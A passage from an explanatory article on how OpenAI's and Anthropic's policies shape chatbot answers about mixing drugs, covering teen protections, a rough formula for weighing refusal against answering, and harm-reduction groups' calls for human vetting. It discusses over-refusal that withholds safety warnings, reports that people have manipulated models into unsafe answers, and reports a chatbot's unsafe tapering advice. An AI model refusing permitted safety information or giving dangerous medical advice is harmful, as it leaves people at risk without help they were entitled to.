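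- **Illicit behaviour.** The model should refuse to help with illegal plans, including by offering "improvements to user-provided plans". It can still explain the possible consequences and suggest alternatives, without judging.
- **Imminent harm.** The model should try to prevent it, suggest safety precautions, and avoid advice that could immediately injure someone if it were wrong.
- **Regulated advice.** On medical matters, the model should inform people without giving the definitive advice that belongs to a licensed professional.

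A warning about a dangerous pair clearly passes all four, unlike a suggested amount. Some other advice is harder to classify. Northern Ireland's leaflet tells people who mix drugs anyway to have someone they trust with them. An assistant that repeats this to someone planning to take two illegal drugs is suggesting a safety precaution, but read literally, it is also improving the plan. OpenAI gives both rules its highest rank, "root", and tells the model to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. The sensible reading is that advice to have a friend present doesn't facilitate drug use, so the rules don't conflict. OpenAI could settle this with one worked example, as it does for gas leaks and chainsaws. The rule on illegal plans also doesn't cover people who mix alcohol with their own prescription, which is legal but can be fatal.

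Mowshowitz points out that the new Spec's explanation of what root rules are for puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on privacy and breaking the law. He considers this a bad change, though he thinks most of the key elements remain. It is certainly the wrong direction for drugs, because a drug's legal status doesn't determine how it affects breathing.

He also quotes a passage close to harm reduction, in which a model should raise consequences the user may have overlooked and help them reflect, but not replace their decision with its own guess about what they "really" want. One of OpenAI's examples is an angry email that the user might later regret. Somebody who is drunk and about to take a sedative is in a similar position, but the harm may be irreversible.

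These rules limit what a charity can build with OpenAI's models. The rule on regulated advice ranks at "developer" level, so a harm-reduction service could change it, for instance by removing a disclaimer that tells every user to see a professional. The service can't override the root rule on illegal plans. OpenAI also promises that ChatGPT will give people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, but only encourages other companies that use its models to do the same. Its separate usage policies deal with misuse, such as scams, that is hard to stop by changing what the model writes.

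All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI says in the 2025 version that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec. When Filter's reporter asked ChatGPT whether it would give advice on doses, it said it would not, but acknowledged that people had manipulated language models into giving unsafe answers. A chatbot's description of its own conduct is weak evidence of how it will behave.

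### Teenagers, and Anthropic's approach

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) asks ChatGPT to take extra care when users aged 13 to 17 discuss "dangerous activities and substances" or want to keep unsafe behaviour secret. ChatGPT should offer safer alternatives, encourage them to find trusted support offline, and urge them to contact emergency services when the risk is imminent. OpenAI has also published teen-safety policies for other developers.

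These are reasonable aims, but the British teenagers interviewed about drug education were afraid of how their school or carers would react, so they may close the app if told to "talk to an adult you trust". RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, and most had told nobody. That survey covers mental health, not drugs, but young people are probably at least as secretive about drugs. Suggesting a confidential helpline as well as a parent would help.

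When OpenAI began introducing software to predict users' ages, it planned to treat anyone it was unsure about as under 18 until they verified their age. An adult who avoids doctors for fear of exposure may not want to verify their age before asking about cocaine, and would then get the version meant for teenagers. The protections also end at 18, and Nelson was already 18 when he first asked about kratom.

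Anthropic relies more on the judgement of its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how its general-purpose models should think and behave. It asks them to weigh carefully the values at stake in avoiding harm, and lists some hard limits, such as never giving significant help with a biological attack. Questions about mixing drugs call for weighing, so a model can warn a frightened user without first deciding whether their plan is illegal. This approach also makes it harder for outsiders to predict an answer from the document, or to show that an answer broke a rule.

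Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to organisations that build on Claude. It sets prohibitions for everyone, stricter requirements for high-risk uses, and further guidelines for public chatbots and products for minors. Anthropic also publishes separate guidance for organisations that serve minors. The policy doesn't "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry", provided the use complies, so a charity isn't ruled out just because it offers harm reduction. Anthropic monitors use to enforce the policy, and a charity that promises anonymity should tell its users about this monitoring.

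### Does refusing do more harm than answering?

People who want chatbots to refuse worry mainly about bad answers that people believe. Brenda Curtis of the US National Institutes of Health, who worked on the study by Giorgi and colleagues, told Filter that replies can sound compassionate and clinically informed while containing critical errors, and that this apparent credibility makes people trust them more. According to a New York Times report republished by The Straits Times, Bowen Wan relied on ChatGPT for decisions about her life as well as her medication, and doctors called the tapering it helped with unsafe. OpenAI also argues that helping someone who has announced an illegal plan implicitly endorses the plan. A model may also repeat the same mistake to thousands of people who can't see each other's conversations, whereas a forum member's mistake affects one thread.

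The argument for answering is that people may still combine the drugs after a refusal. They may guess, ask the seller, or find a forum post from someone who mixed the same drugs and felt fine. Some will conclude that the chatbot knows nothing about drugs and not ask again when they are in trouble. Curtis herself sees potential in AI for people in recovery, because it is cheap, anonymous and easy to reach.

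Put roughly, answering does less harm than refusing when

*p* × *a* < *q*

where *p* is the chance that the chatbot's answer is dangerously wrong, *q* is the chance that someone it turns away finds a dangerously wrong answer elsewhere, and *a* is how many times likelier people are to act on an error from the chatbot. In HRIPBench, GPT-4.1 wrongly answered "yes" on about 23 of 1,638 yes-or-no questions, or 1.4%. If *q* were 10%, people would have to be about seven times likelier to act on the chatbot's errors before refusing became the better policy. But *q* is a guess, nobody has measured *a*, and long conversations probably raise *p*. The formula also leaves out people whom an answer encourages to mix. A company could estimate *q* by asking users, the day after a refusal, where they went next and what they were told.

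Much of the disagreement about answering disappears when different kinds of information are treated separately. An assistant can refuse to give amounts or suggest another drug to add, which are the worst cases of answering. It can always provide warnings, danger signs and advice on basic protection such as filters, because the worst cases of refusing involve withholding these. Few people on either side would object to this approach.

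The remaining practice is reassurance. If an assistant repeats TripSit's "Low Risk" rating for a pair of drugs, it lends its own authority to a label that a volunteer chose and that may have no source. If it calls every combination dangerous, people will stop believing its warnings about those that are, such as opioids with alcohol. The best option is probably to name the chart, give its label and any reason listed, and add what could still go wrong. People can then judge the chart for themselves, because they know where the label came from.

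### What INPUD asks for

The International Network of People who Use Drugs (INPUD) describes itself in *About Us* as a global organisation of current and former drug users that promotes their health and defends their rights. Its communications lead, Lana Durjava, told Filter that AI may draw conclusions too general for a particular person's difficulties, and that it can't feel responsible for the consequences of its advice. She accepts that AI will be used, provided that people supervise it, with "some discreet human vetting" of its replies, and that people who use drugs take part in planning, design, delivery, monitoring and evaluation. She also warns against treating it as a technical fix for social problems.

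Curtis wants similar safeguards: clinical validation, routes to human help for people who are suicidal or acutely unwell, regular checks for errors and bias, and disclosure that the user is talking to software.

Durjava's point about feeling matters less than it seems to, because a volunteer who would feel remorse can give the same fatal advice as a program that feels nothing. The demand for vetting is stronger, and whether it is practical depends on the size of the service. At two minutes each, one person could read all of Drugbot's 100 or so daily messages in about three hours and 20 minutes, so a small service could do this if it could pay someone. Nobody could read all of ChatGPT's conversations, and most users wouldn't want them to. OpenAI could instead have people approve its standard warnings in advance and review a sample of conversations about depressants. At either service, having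 a person check every reply before it goes out would make people in danger wait, so the emergency advice has to be right beforehand.

People who use drugs would catch different errors than a pharmacologist would. They know the current slang, which warnings sound false, and why somebody might refuse an ambulance. But they are no more likely than most people to spot a rare interaction with a heart medicine, so a service needs pharmacologists as well.

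INPUD is also concerned about money and control. Its *Integration Without Erasure* (2026) is about merging HIV and tuberculosis services into general health systems, not about AI. In it, executive director Anton Basenko insists that community-led services are permanent and that change must happen "with us, not to us". The same objection would apply to a health authority that bought a chatbot and cut its peer workers. INPUD has an interest here, because it speaks for organisations that would lose funding. But a bot can't connect someone with a peer worker whose job has been cut. Paige Hoe, who leads Cranstoun's innovation programme, told Filter that Drugbot is "the doorway, not the destination". A funder could hold the charity to that by asking how many Drugbot users go on to reach a person, and whether staff are available when users seek help.
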